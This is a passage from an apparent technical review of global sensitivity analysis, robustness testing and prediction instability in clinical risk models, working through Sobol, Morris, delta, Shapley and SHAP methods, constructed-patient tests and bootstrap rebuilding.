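The next table keeps the invented model the same and changes only the proportion of patients with B. Shares are rounded.

| Patients with B | Share of A | Share of B | Share of interaction | Risk that B adds for a carrier |
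|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 20 to 50 points |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 20 to 50 points |
| 0.1% | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 20 to 50 points |

The variance due to B alone is 0.35² × q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of patients with B. When B is rare, this variance shrinks almost in proportion to q, although the infection is just as dangerous for a patient who has it. If one patient in 10,000 had B, its total index would be about 0.015, and an analyst simplifying the model might well remove B.

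A Sobol index measures how much an attribute contributes to differences in estimated risk across a population, but a doctor treating an infected patient needs to know how the infection changes that patient's estimate. Analysts can report the average and largest change among carriers alongside the index. They can also repeat the analysis with the infection present in half of patients, as long as they make clear that the result no longer describes the hospital's population. The same caution applies to dangerous extremes of continuous attributes, such as very low blood pressure.

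### Slopes, steps and categories

Derivative-based measures use the slope of the output. The usual one is the average squared slope:

vᵢ = E[(∂Y/∂Xᵢ)²]

In the example with B in half of patients, the slope for A is 0.10 or 0.40, so v is 0.085. *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) relates v to the total index for independent attributes that are uniform between 0 and 1. If the output is linear in each attribute, the total index is exactly v/(12 Var(Y)), which for A gives 0.19, as before. Otherwise it is at most v/(π² Var(Y)), which for A would be 0.23. A small v therefore guarantees a small total index, and estimating v often takes far fewer model runs than estimating the index directly.

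There is no derivative with respect to B, because an infection is either present or absent. Derivatives are also uninformative for models built from decision trees, even when the attributes are continuous. The output of such a model is constant between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and v would make every attribute look irrelevant.

Morris screening, introduced in 1991, uses finite steps. The analyst places each attribute on a grid of evenly spaced levels, starts from a random patient, and changes the attributes one after another by a fixed step, keeping each change. Each path takes d + 1 model runs for d attributes, and the analyst repeats the process from several random starting points. An elementary effect is the change in output divided by the step size. A large mean across paths indicates an influential attribute, and a large standard deviation indicates a curved effect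 or an interaction. For A in the example, the elementary effects are 0.10 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

Positive and negative effects can cancel out in the mean, for example when both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. The standard correction is to average the absolute values of the effects, as Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) describe in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*.

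Morris screening does not account for how common each level of an input is. The mean effect of B is 0.35 whether half of patients have B or only one in 10,000 do, so the method is a useful first search for dangers that affect few patients.

The fixed step is poorly suited to unordered categories. Suppose an analyst codes the blood groups A, B, AB and O as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and uses a step of 2/3. The method then compares A with AB and B with O, but never compares the other four pairs. Coding the groups in another order would change the result. It is better to switch at random between any two categories and record the plain difference in output. Sobol indices do not depend on the coding, because relabelling the categories does not change their probabilities or the model's estimates for them.

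Many machine-learning models use one-hot coding, which stores a category as several yes/no columns, exactly one of which is 1. An analyst has to vary these columns together, as a single attribute. If the four blood-group columns are treated as independent attributes, each equal to 1 with probability 1/4, 58% of the synthetic patients will have no blood group or more than one.

### The whole distribution instead of the variance

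Variance can be a poor summary when the output is skewed or has several peaks, as estimated risks often are. Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, proposed an index based on the entire distribution of the output:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |g(y) − g(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here g(y) is the density of the output when all attributes vary, and g(y | Xᵢ) is its density when attribute i is known. The integral is the area between the two curves. Delta ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when the output is independent of the attribute.

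Delta and the Sobol indices can rank attributes differently. On a standard test function with three inputs, Borgonovo obtained these values:

| Input | Delta | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| X₂ | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| X₃ | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

X₁ contributes most to the variance, but X₂ changes the shape of the distribution most. Replacing risks with log-odds, or making any other change of scale that preserves their order, also leaves delta unchanged, so delta avoids the scale problem of Sobol indices. Borgonovo's original procedure for estimating delta needs many model runs because it samples values of each attribute and then, for each value, samples all the others. With 20 attributes and 1,000 samples at each stage, it takes 20 million runs, although later methods can reuse an existing set of runs.

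Delta is worse than the Sobol indices at detecting rare risk factors. In the invented model, estimates lie between 5% and 15% without B and between 25% and 65% with it. Because these ranges do not overlap, delta for B is 2q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of patients with B. Delta falls from 0.50 when half of patients have B to 0.02 when 1% do, while the first-order Sobol index falls only to 0.56. Variance squares each deviation, so a few patients with very high estimates still contribute a lot to it.

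Another weakness of delta is that it does not reflect the size of A's effect. Once A is known, only two estimates are possible, one with B and one without, so the output no longer has a density. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends the definition to such cases through the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. That distance is 1 between a distribution on two points and a continuous one, so A has the maximum delta of 1. Delta would still be 1 if A's effect were a thousand times smaller. The problem arises here because A is the only continuous attribute.

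*Introducing δ-XAI* (De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues, 2024) adapted delta to single patients and decision thresholds. This version measures how much an attribute's value changes the probability that the estimate exceeds the threshold. If 1% of patients have B and the threshold is 10%, the estimate exceeds the threshold for 50.5% of all patients and for every patient with B. The index for a patient with B is therefore 1 − 0.505 = 0.495, so it does reflect the danger of having B.

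### Shapley effects and SHAP values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Each member receives the amount they add to the earnings when they join, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Two popular methods with easily confused names apply the Shapley value to models.

Shapley effects divide the variance of the output among the attributes. The value of a set of attributes u is Var[E(Y | Xᵤ)], the variance that those attributes explain together. When attributes are independent, Shapley effects split the variance from each interaction equally among the attributes involved. In the example with B in half of patients, A gets 0.14 plus half of 0.05, or about 0.16, and B gets 0.84. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, note that under independence, a Shapley effect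 always lies between the first-order and total indices. After division by the total variance, Shapley effects add up to 1, while total indices generally do not.

SHAP values, which are popular in machine learning, divide one patient's estimate among the attributes. Each set of attributes u has the score E(Y | Xᵤ = xᵤ), the average estimate among patients who have the same values of those attributes as this patient. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's estimate and the overall average, and they can be negative.

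The two methods respond in opposite ways when B becomes rare. For a patient with A = 1 and B present, the estimate is 65%.

| Patients with B | Average estimate | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B | Shapley effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.5% | +16 points | +21 points | 0.84 |
| 1% | 10.4% | +13 points | +42 points | 0.58 |

SHAP compares the carrier with an average patient, who is now much less likely to have the infection. Many papers rank attributes by their mean absolute SHAP value over all patients, which would again be small for a rare attribute.

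The next table lists which attributes each method can handle. The last column follows *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*.

| Method | Continuous attributes | Discrete attributes | Allows correlated attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative-based measures | Yes, if the output is smooth | No | No |
| Morris screening | Yes | Ordered levels; categories need a modified step | No |
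| Sobol indices | Yes | Yes, by sampling or enumeration | No |
| Delta | Yes | Yes, with the general definition | Yes |
| Shapley effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Correlated attributes and impossible patients

Clinical attributes are almost always correlated, and sampling them independently creates synthetic patients who could not exist in reality. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are women and 10% of the women are pregnant. Independent sampling would make 2.5% of the synthetic patients pregnant men. It would also produce some patients whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than their systolic.

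A model will return an estimate for a pregnant man, but no development data support it. Such estimates can dominate the analysis. If the model gave all pregnant men 90% and everyone else an average of 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, these impossible patients would account for almost 90% of the variance. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, accept that these estimates describe the model accurately but question the value of explaining a model where it doesn't reflect anything real.

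Sampling real patients solves that problem, but it makes the terms of the variance decomposition correlated, so the indices are no longer shares of the total variance. Owen and Prieur analyse a model that returns one of two correlated, normally distributed attributes. Suppose the attributes are creatinine and urea, two blood tests of kidney function with a correlation of 0.8, and the model uses only creatinine.

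| Index | Creatinine (used) | Urea (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol indices, sampling independently | 1 | 0 |
| First-order index, real correlation | 1 | 0.64 |
| Total index, real correlation | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shapley effect, real correlation | 0.68 | 0.32 |

When attributes are correlated, a total index can be lower than the first-order index, which is impossible when they are independent. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, point out that fixing one attribute in correlated data also changes the distribution of the others. The indices in the table are all valid, but they measure different things. Urea has a total index of zero because changing the urea result in a patient's record would not change the estimate, but its first-order index is 0.64 because somebody who knew only that result could predict the estimate fairly well.

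The easiest remedy is to group correlated attributes, for example as "kidney function", and calculate one index for each group. The ordinary decomposition holds again if the groups are independent of one another. Iooss and Prieur consider this unsatisfactory because analysts may need an index for each attribute. In clinical data, age is also correlated with nearly everything, so the groups can become very large.

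Another approach transforms the attributes into independent ones. Iooss and Prieur describe a version with four indices per attribute. Two "full" indices include what the attribute shares with the others, and two "independent" indices exclude it. For urea, the full first-order index is 0.64 and the independent total index is 0, which together show that urea's influence comes from what it shares with the other attributes. The method generally requires the distribution of each attribute given the others, and Iooss and Prieur describe it only for continuous attributes.

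Statisticians have also generalised the variance decomposition. Owen and Prieur reject the generalised version as a measure of importance because it can be negative, so an attribute that the model ignores could rank above one that it uses. The theory also does not cover data with impossible combinations, such as male and pregnant, or even ordinary correlated normal distributions.

Shapley effects avoid these problems. They are never negative, they add up to the total variance, and they exist even when some combinations of input values are impossible. However, urea gets a Shapley effect of 0.32 even though the model does not use it. In general, the unused attribute in Owen and Prieur's example gets ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation. A nonzero value is reasonable for measuring how much information an attribute carries, but it would badly mislead someone checking whether a model uses a patient's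 ethnicity.

Shapley effects are also hard to compute. A model with 20 attributes has over a million subsets, although one can sample random orders of the attributes instead of using every subset. For each subset, the analyst has to fix some attributes and draw the rest from their distribution among matching patients. Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, explain that the hybrid tables used for Sobol indices would destroy the correlations between attributes. They instead explore each conditional distribution with a Markov chain, which is a sequence of random moves. Estimates from a chain that stops after finitely many moves are usually biased, so Hirono and Goda run a delayed copy beside it and remove the bias using the differences between the two chains up to the point where they meet. They prove that the corrected estimates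 are unbiased under suitable conditions. The method assumes that one can already draw complete, realistic patients from a known distribution, so a hospital would first have to build a good model of its population.

SHAP software often avoids conditional sampling by treating the attributes as independent, which produces patients with impossible combinations of attributes. Using the real correlations instead changes how SHAP divides credit among the attributes, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) illustrates with linear models. Anyone reading a SHAP plot needs to know which approach produced it.

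Graphs of a single attribute's effect have the same problem. A partial dependence plot for blood pressure sets every patient's pressure to 80, averages the model's estimates, and repeats this for other values. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes such plots as unsuitable for correlated attributes. Accumulated local effects are a better choice. To find the effect of blood pressure around 80, this method slightly changes the pressure only in patients whose pressure is already near 80 and averages the resulting changes in the estimates. It repeats this along the scale and adds up the averages.

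Scholbeck and colleagues similarly suggest calculating slopes and elementary effects only where the development data are dense. This excludes impossible patients, such as a pregnant man, but it also excludes rare patients, including some of the sickest. A patient with a systolic pressure of 60 mmHg, for example, is rare but belongs in the analysis. Pias and colleagues found that models could fail on seriously ill patients, whom an analysis confined to dense regions might leave out.

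The remedy should depend on the purpose. Shapley effects are the best option for learning which attributes carry the information behind the estimates, if the analyst can sample realistic patients. To learn how the model's estimate changes when a patient deteriorates, it makes more sense to change blood pressure, pulse and lactate together, as they change in real patients.

### What an index shows about stability

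A sensitivity index measures a kind of stability in the estimates of one finished model. If the attributes are independent, 2 × Tᵢ × Var(Y) is the average squared change in the estimate when a clerical error replaces a patient's value of attribute i with that of another patient chosen at random. If the total index Tᵢ is zero, such an error never changes the estimate. In the example where half of patients have B, the root mean square change is 12 percentage points for A and 25 for B.

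For small measurement errors, the slope is more useful. A random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 in A moves the estimate by about 0.05 × √0.085, or 1.5 percentage points.

Sensitivity indices do not measure prediction instability, which can be assessed only by rebuilding the model. If a model built from a second sample of patients halved every patient's estimated risk, the Sobol indices, delta and the normalised Shapley effects would stay the same. Conversely, if two attributes are almost perfectly correlated, one rebuilt model may use the first and another the second. The attributes' total indices under independent sampling would then differ completely between the two models, even though the estimates for real patients hardly changed.

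Nor do the indices reveal whether the model is right, since no patient outcomes enter the calculation. Dividing every estimate by 100, which ruined ADNEX's calibration in the earlier example, leaves the Sobol indices, delta and normalised Shapley effects unchanged. So does replacing the invented model by

risk = 0.70 − (0.05 + 0.10A + 0.20B + 0.30AB)

In this version, a serious infection lowers the risk by 20 to 50 points, but its first-order index is still 0.81. A doctor would notice the mistake immediately from a plot of the estimates with and without infection, so analysts should always show an effect's direction and size along with its index.

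Even an effect in the expected direction may not be causal. Scholbeck and colleagues stress that a predictive model alone cannot establish whether changing an attribute would change the actual outcome. For example, a model might assign a higher risk of death to patients on oxygen because sicker patients receive it. Oxygen use could then have a large sensitivity index, but withdrawing oxygen to lower the predicted risk could kill the patient.

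## Experiments that vary the patient's attributes

Few researchers have published global sensitivity analyses of clinical prediction models. De Carlo and colleagues note that these methods are mostly used on mechanistic and statistical models of human and natural systems. For example, *Subject-specific modeling of response to physical stress via hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal and sympathoadrenal axes* uses Morris screening on a model of stress hormones, but it varies constants in the model's equations, not entries in a patient's record. Other clinical papers use "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else. For its sensitivity analysis, *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis* removes an organ-failure score, pneumonia and antibiotics from the candidate attributes and rebuilds the model.

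### Global sensitivity analyses of clinical models

Deatsch, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of future aging-related slow gait and its determinants*, calculated Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. They used records of 1,363 people in a long-running Baltimore study to predict who walks slowly or will do so within six or ten years. Their neural network and logistic regression took 15 attributes. Four were continuous (age, body mass index, grip strength and a cognitive test score), one was a five-point rating of sleep, and ten were yes/no, such as diabetes and previous stroke. The strongest determinants were age, body mass index, sleep and grip strength.

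All four are among the five attributes with more than two possible values. This pattern may reflect how people age, but the method could also produce it. A rare attribute such as stroke, sampled at its real frequency, has a small Sobol index even if strokes greatly slow the people who have them. Sampling a continuous attribute evenly over its whole range raises its index, because extreme values get more weight than they have in the population. The ranking therefore depends on the distributions the analyst chooses.

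*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) applies the Sobol method to a neural network trained on a small diabetes dataset. Several records in that dataset use zero to mark a missing insulin level or skinfold thickness. If an analyst samples those columns with the zeros left in, some of the variance attributed to insulin will be due to whether it was measured.

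*HearteXplain* applies Morris screening to a model of acute heart failure and interprets the standard deviation of an attribute's elementary effects as a measure of stability. An attribute is stable in this sense if its effect is similar across patients and starting values. Neither this measure nor the Sobol studies show whether a model built from another sample would give the same estimates.

The "global sensitivity analysis" in *Machine learning algorithms to predict feeding practices during diarrheal disease* (Yehuala, Baykemagn and Terefe, 2025) is a SHAP summary plot. Yehuala and colleagues used survey data on 20,059 children in 12 East African countries to predict whether a mother gave a child with diarrhoea more food and fluids than usual. The plot has a dot for each child and attribute, positioned by how much the attribute raised or lowered that child's estimate compared with the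 average. They present it partly as a check of the model's stability and robustness. The plot shows which attributes influence the estimates, but not how one child's estimate would change if an attribute changed, or whether a rebuilt model would give similar results.

They also developed the models on surveys up to 2020 and tested them on later ones, where their best model had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.97 in the main analysis. This is a useful external validation but not a sensitivity analysis. The way the researchers prepared the data would also have limited an analysis that varied the inputs. They converted continuous attributes into categories, such as 25–34 and 35–49 for the mother's age, so changing her age from 25 to 34 cannot change the estimate, but changing it from 34 to 35 may make the estimate jump.

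### Delta for a single patient

De Carlo and colleagues tested their single-patient version of the delta index, δ-XAI, only on simulated data and linear regression models, and left clinical tests for later. It usually ranked attributes in the same order as Shapley values. One disagreement involved the model

Y = 1000X₁ + 50X₂ + 50X₃

in which the attributes were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The case to explain had X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 2, so Y was 100. Shapley values ranked X₃ first, because it was the only attribute that differed from its average. δ-XAI ranked X₁ first. Learning that X₁ is 0 makes an output near 100 about five times as likely, because it rules out the very large positive and negative values, while learning that X₃ is 2 hardly changes the probability. Both rankings are defensible, but a doctor who wants to know why a patient's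 risk is above average would probably find the Shapley ranking more useful.

To check its own stability, the method recalculates the index on bootstrap samples of the training data and gives the effect a direction only if more than 95% of the samples agree. The model stays fixed, so this check measures how much the explanation depends on the reference patients.

De Carlo and colleagues also claim that the index is robust to correlated attributes, but their evidence is weak. Their software sets an attribute to the patient's value in every record and leaves the other attributes unchanged, which breaks the correlations. In their test, the index correctly gave no credit to X₄, an attribute that the model did not use but that had a correlation of 0.99 with X₁. But the test case had X₁ = 0.1 and X₄ = 1. With that correlation, X₁ would be more than six standard deviations below its expected value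 given X₄, so such a patient would practically never occur.

### Testing models on constructed patients

Pias and colleagues changed patients' records directly and checked whether the models raised an alert. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 21,139 | 17, measured over 48 hours | 13.2% |
| eICU (intensive care) | 30,681 | Similar to MIMIC-III | 11.5% |
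| SEER breast cancer | 248,751 | 7 continuous, 49 categorical | 12.7% |
| SEER lung cancer | 205,555 | 7 continuous, 40 categorical | 84% |

The intensive care models predicted death in hospital, and the cancer models predicted five-year survival. The three mortality models tested in the most detail were a logistic regression on summaries of each vital sign, such as its mean and minimum; an LSTM, a neural network that reads the record hour by hour; and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

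The researchers built each test patient from the record of a real survivor with healthy vital signs. They set one vital sign, such as breathing rate, to each value in its observed range in turn, with some random variation from hour to hour, and left the rest of the record unchanged. In other cases they changed two or six vital signs together. This produced 177,507 test patients for the mortality models, and two doctors reviewed 18 of them.

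The researchers had already recalibrated the models using isotonic regression, which replaces a model's raw scores with observed frequencies from a validation set, using a curve that never falls as the score rises. They then chose a decision threshold, which was 22% for the three mortality models. Recalibration did not make the models responsive, because isotonic regression still gives patients with the same raw score the same estimate, even if one has dangerously low blood oxygen. It also cannot reverse the order of two patients whom the model has ranked wrongly.

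The table gives the proportion or number of test patients that each model recognised.

| Test patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign at a dangerous level | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several at dangerous levels | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One steadily worsening (9 cases) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Three steadily worsening (3 cases) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

No model was best for every condition. The channel-wise LSTM barely reacted to abnormal blood sugar or low oxygen. Its estimates averaged only 5% for very rapid breathing and ranged from 1% to 8% for a body temperature below 34 °C. The LSTM responded to rapid breathing, low temperature, and both high and low systolic blood pressure, but not to low oxygen, slow breathing or fever. The logistic regression responded to low oxygen, but its estimate can only rise or only fall as a vital sign increases, so it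 could signal danger at only one end of each vital sign's range.

This also explains the model's result of 6.2%. Most of its weights were negative, including the one for temperature. When the researchers raised six vital signs to dangerous levels at once, the model's estimate fell below its estimate for the healthy patient in every case.

The LSTM's relative success with worsening patients is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the LSTM itself to create those 12 cases. They used gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a healthy record in the direction that most increases the model's error. For a patient labelled as a survivor, a larger error means a higher estimated risk of death, so the method searched for the kinds of deterioration to which the LSTM was most sensitive.

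The models also gave erratic estimates for discrete attributes. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates a patient's eye opening, speech and movement, and lower scores mean more serious impairment. For a patient with normal eye and speech scores, the channel-wise LSTM estimated a 1% risk of death when the movement score was 1 out of 6 and 58% when it was 3, although 3 is better. Logistic regression was more consistent here and estimated a risk of at least 30% for every severe case.

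Other models and training methods did not solve the problem. A transformer, a newer kind of neural network, responded more than the LSTM but still missed slow breathing and high temperatures. A random forest responded well to most vital signs, though not to very rapid breathing, while two other methods based on decision trees hardly reacted. Training on extra synthetic deaths, or giving real deaths more weight, helped little and sometimes made the response worse. Pias and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the training data, which lacked extreme values. Intensive care staff would normally treat very low blood sugar quickly, so few records can exist of patients who had it for 48 hours.

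### How much the percentages mean

The study's headline result is that the mortality models missed 66% of injuries. Virginia Tech wrote in a news release about the study, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, that hospitals using current models would miss that share of critical injuries. The experiment cannot support this forecast because the researchers inferred most of the labels, built their own models on public datasets, and did not construct test patients in proportion to how often each condition occurs.

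In a breast cancer test, the success rate depended heavily on the mix of cases. The neural network raised an alert for 74.4% of the 6,780 cases with the most affected lymph nodes, but for none of the 270 and 546 cases in the two lower stages. Pooling all the cases gives the reported success rate of 66.4%, while counting the three stages equally would give 25%.

The labels are another weakness, especially for cancer. The researchers labelled every case with a tumour grade of 2, 3 or 4 as a death, and the model raised an alert for only 7.4% of the survivors' records after they changed the grade to 3. In the real data, only 19% of patients with grade 3 tumours and 21% of those with grade 4 died within five years. A model that gave all these patients an 80% chance of survival would be roughly calibrated, but because the alert threshold was 71% survival, it would never raise an alert and would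 fail every case. For the mortality models too, the right answer for a patient with one abnormal vital sign is a probability, and it may be below 22%.

Some of the constructed patients are also implausible. Pias and colleagues varied breast tumour size from 0 to 986 millimetres, the range in the dataset. Their counts imply that the sizes were evenly spread, so about three-quarters of these test patients had a tumour more than 25 centimetres across. They also included every combination of the three coma-scale scores. One of their examples of an LSTM error is a patient who has a normal speech score but does not open their eyes or move at all.

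The researchers measured how unusual the test patients were using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. For patients with several abnormal vital signs, the average distance from the original data was 33.4, compared with 12.4 between the ordinary training and test sets. For breast cancer cases with three attributes changed, it was 9.8, compared with 2.1 between the ordinary sets. The researchers suggest that this smaller shift partly explains why the breast cancer model did better, recognising at least 90% of those cases. But the distance depends on the units of the attributes, so comparing it across datasets is risky. Relative to the distance between ordinary sets, the cancer cases were further away (4.7 times, against 2.7 for the patients with abnormal vital signs), so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failures.

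Pias and colleagues accept that poor performance on such unfamiliar patients is expected, but consider it unacceptable in clinical use because such patients could occur. This argument holds for very low blood pressure or oxygen, but not for a tumour almost a metre wide. A model used on a ward produces an estimate for any record it receives, and a doctor cannot tell from a low estimate that the training data included no similar patient.

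The most convincing results do not depend on the labels or the mix of cases. A risk estimate that falls when six vital signs all become dangerously high is wrong whatever the patient's exact risk. A hospital could run a small version of this test by asking its doctors to describe about 20 realistic ways a patient could deteriorate and checking that each one raises the estimate. To find out whether the estimate rises enough, the hospital would have to check calibration in real patients with the same condition, if its records contain enough of them.

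Pias and colleagues also discuss two safeguards for models that fail. Simple medical rules could identify obviously ill patients before their records reach the model, or software could detect records that differ greatly from the training data. The rules would take a lot of manual work to write, especially for vital signs that change over time, and a detector that is too strict would flag too many patients for staff to review.

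### Re-encoded inputs and shifted thresholds

A model's decision should also stay the same when the patient's condition hasn't changed, such as when a hospital switches to a different unit for blood sugar. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) include a test for this in the set they propose in *RISED*. They change how the inputs are recorded and measure the proportion of patients whose estimates cross the decision threshold, averaged over several such changes. In a second test, they keep the records the same, move the threshold from 50% to values between 10% and 90%, and record the largest proportion of patients whose classification changes.

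| Dataset | Test patients | AUROC | Flipped by changed inputs | Flipped by moving the threshold, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 2,000 | 0.961 | 6.4% | 19.9% |
| Heart disease (1989) | 61 | 0.867 | 7.8% | 34.4% |
| Diabetes, 130 US hospitals | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.04% | 49.1% |
| NHIS survey 2024, heart disease | 1,950 | 0.836 | 1.1% | 22.5% |
| NHIS survey 2023, diabetes | 5,423 | 0.839 | 1.7% | 32.5% |
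| NHANES survey 2021–2023, diabetes | 820 | 0.964 | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| BRFSS survey 2024, heart disease | 8,978 | 0.767 | 3.6% | 64.2% |

The default pass marks are 5% for changed inputs and 10% for moved thresholds. A model passes or fails only if the whole 95% confidence interval is on one side of the mark. By this rule, five of the six models of real patients passed the test for changed inputs, and none passed the test for moved thresholds.

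Two of the changes to the synthetic patients added random noise, and the other two multiplied age by 1.05 or 1.06. These were not really equivalent encodings, since a 60-year-old became at least 63. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the noise as a baseline and advise hospitals to test the changes they expect, such as a new version of diagnostic codes. They acknowledge that a model's score depends on the changes chosen.

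The score also depends on the decision threshold. The diabetes model has an AUROC of only 0.636, and its very low rate of 0.04% probably arises because it gave very few patients a risk near the 50% threshold. When nearly every patient's predicted risk is far below the threshold, changing an attribute rarely changes the decision. At a threshold of 10%, the model might have looked much less stable.

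The threshold test is harder to defend as a test of quality. Moving the threshold from 50% to 10% reclassifies exactly those patients whose estimates fall between the two. A perfectly calibrated model with estimates spread evenly from 0 to 100% would fail, because 40% of patients would be reclassified. No patients would be reclassified by a useless model that gave everyone a 5% risk, so it would pass. Two clinicians who choose 10% and 50% disagree greatly about the harms of treatment, so they should treat different patients. Small shifts around the threshold actually in use are more informative. Moving it by five percentage points reclassified only about 2% of the synthetic patients.

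Bellibatlu and colleagues say that the pass marks are starting values informed by published conventions and that users should adjust them. Changing a pass mark can change the result, as with the model for synthetic patients, which fails the input test at 5% but passes at 7.5%. A hospital could set a better pass mark by asking how many of the patients whose predictions flipped would be harmed.

The input test is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, and it can reveal differences that AUROC does not. On the synthetic patients, three types of model had AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.963, but changing the inputs flipped 6.4% of decisions with XGBoost (a method based on decision trees), 2.7% with logistic regression and 1.9% with a random forest.

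### Are importance rankings reproducible?

Many studies of a model's inputs end with a ranking of attributes, and some researchers base advice on these rankings. Yehuala and colleagues, for example, recommend that child health programmes focus on determinants such as mothers' employment and antenatal visits. Such advice relies partly on the assumption that another sample would produce a similar ranking.

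Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested this assumption for 14 ways of measuring importance, including Shapley values. They split each of many public datasets at random into training and test data, built the models, ranked the attributes, and repeated the process 100 times. One of their measures of agreement between two rankings A and B is the average overlap of the first k places:

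(1/k) × Σ |A_d ∩ B_d| / d, for d from 1 to k

Here A_d and B_d are the top d attributes in each ranking. Suppose one ranking begins with age, blood pressure and lactate, and another with blood pressure, age and lactate. The overlap is 0 for the top attribute and 1 for both the top two and the top three, so the average is 0.67. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

Agreement was generally low, particularly in classification tasks such as predicting whether a patient will die. In one genetic dataset, a method that shuffles a random forest's inputs scored over 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset. Different methods also disagreed on the same data, even when the models predicted about equally well.

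In most datasets, a method's accuracy was not significantly related to the stability of its ranking of attributes by importance. One of the two exceptions was largely due to neural networks that had both low accuracy and unstable rankings. A high AUROC is therefore no reason to trust a model's published list of important attributes.

Few of the datasets were medical, and some had thousands of attributes, which makes a stable ranking harder to achieve than in a typical clinical model with 10 or 20. The experiment also rebuilt the model each time, so a ranking could change because of the new model or because of noise in the importance measure. Closely correlated attributes, such as creatinine and urea, can swap ranks from one model to the next. Gan and colleagues found that predictions were notably more stable than rankings.

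An unstable ranking of attributes may therefore not affect a doctor who uses only the estimated risk. It matters more to a team that uses the ranking to decide which attributes to stop collecting, or to a health programme that uses it to decide what to change. Either could repeat the analysis on bootstrap samples and report how often each attribute ranks in the top five.

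## Experiments that rebuild the model on other samples or random seeds

Rebuilding a model tends to change patients' estimated risks less than it changes which attributes matter most, but the same patient can still receive very different estimates. How much the estimates vary depends on what changes between builds, which may be the sample of patients, the random numbers the fitting software uses, or the method itself.

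### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins define stability at four levels: the model's average estimated risk, the whole distribution of its estimates, its estimates for subgroups, and its estimates for individuals.

They demonstrated the levels with simulated patients, half of whom had the outcome. A single attribute determined each patient's true risk, and ten other attributes were noise. The researchers drew 1,000 samples of 100 patients and built a model on each using LASSO, a version of logistic regression that shrinks the weights and sets some to zero. They then applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 new patients.

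The true average risk was 50%, and 95% of the models estimated it at between 42% and 58%. In a low-risk subgroup, the average estimate mostly fell between 10% and 30%. For one patient with a true risk of about 50%, the estimates ranged from 14% to 85%, so a doctor would have reassured the patient or prepared for a bad outcome depending on which model they used.

With samples of 5,000 patients, nearly all the models estimated an average risk between 49% and 51%, but their estimates for a patient with a true risk of 50% still varied by about 10 percentage points in each direction.

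### Rebuilding a model from one dataset

Real developers have one dataset and cannot draw 1,000 new ones, so Riley and Collins use bootstrapping:

1. Use the original model to estimate the risk of every patient in the development data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size from those data.
3. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on this sample, including any selection of attributes and tuning of settings.
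4. Use the rebuilt model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 rebuilt models.
6. Compare each patient's original estimate with the estimates from the rebuilt models.

For patient i, with original estimate pᵢ and estimate pᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ from rebuilt model b, the mean absolute difference over B rebuilt models is

MAPEᵢ = (1/B) Σ | pᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − pᵢ |

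The average MAPE is the mean of the individual patients' MAPEs. An average MAPE of 0.03 means that the rebuilt models' estimates differ from the original model's by 3 percentage points on average. If a patient's rebuilt estimates are normally distributed around the original one, their 95% range is about 4.9 times as wide as the patient's MAPE, or about 15 percentage points for a patient with a MAPE of 0.03.

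An average can also hide very unstable estimates for a few patients, so Riley and Collins recommend several plots. A prediction instability plot shows every rebuilt estimate against the patient's original estimate, and a similar plot shows each patient's MAPE. Calibration and decision curves for the rebuilt models, drawn over the original curves, show whether calibration and net benefit are as uncertain as the individual estimates. Developers can also plot each patient's classification instability index, which is the proportion of rebuilt models that put the patient on the other side of a given decision threshold from the original model.

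Rebuilding a model on other samples is an older idea than machine learning in medicine. Altman and Andersen bootstrapped a survival model in 1989 and found that the resulting intervals for patients' risks were markedly wider than those from the original model alone. The original intervals did not account for the choice of attributes, which the bootstrap repeated for every sample.

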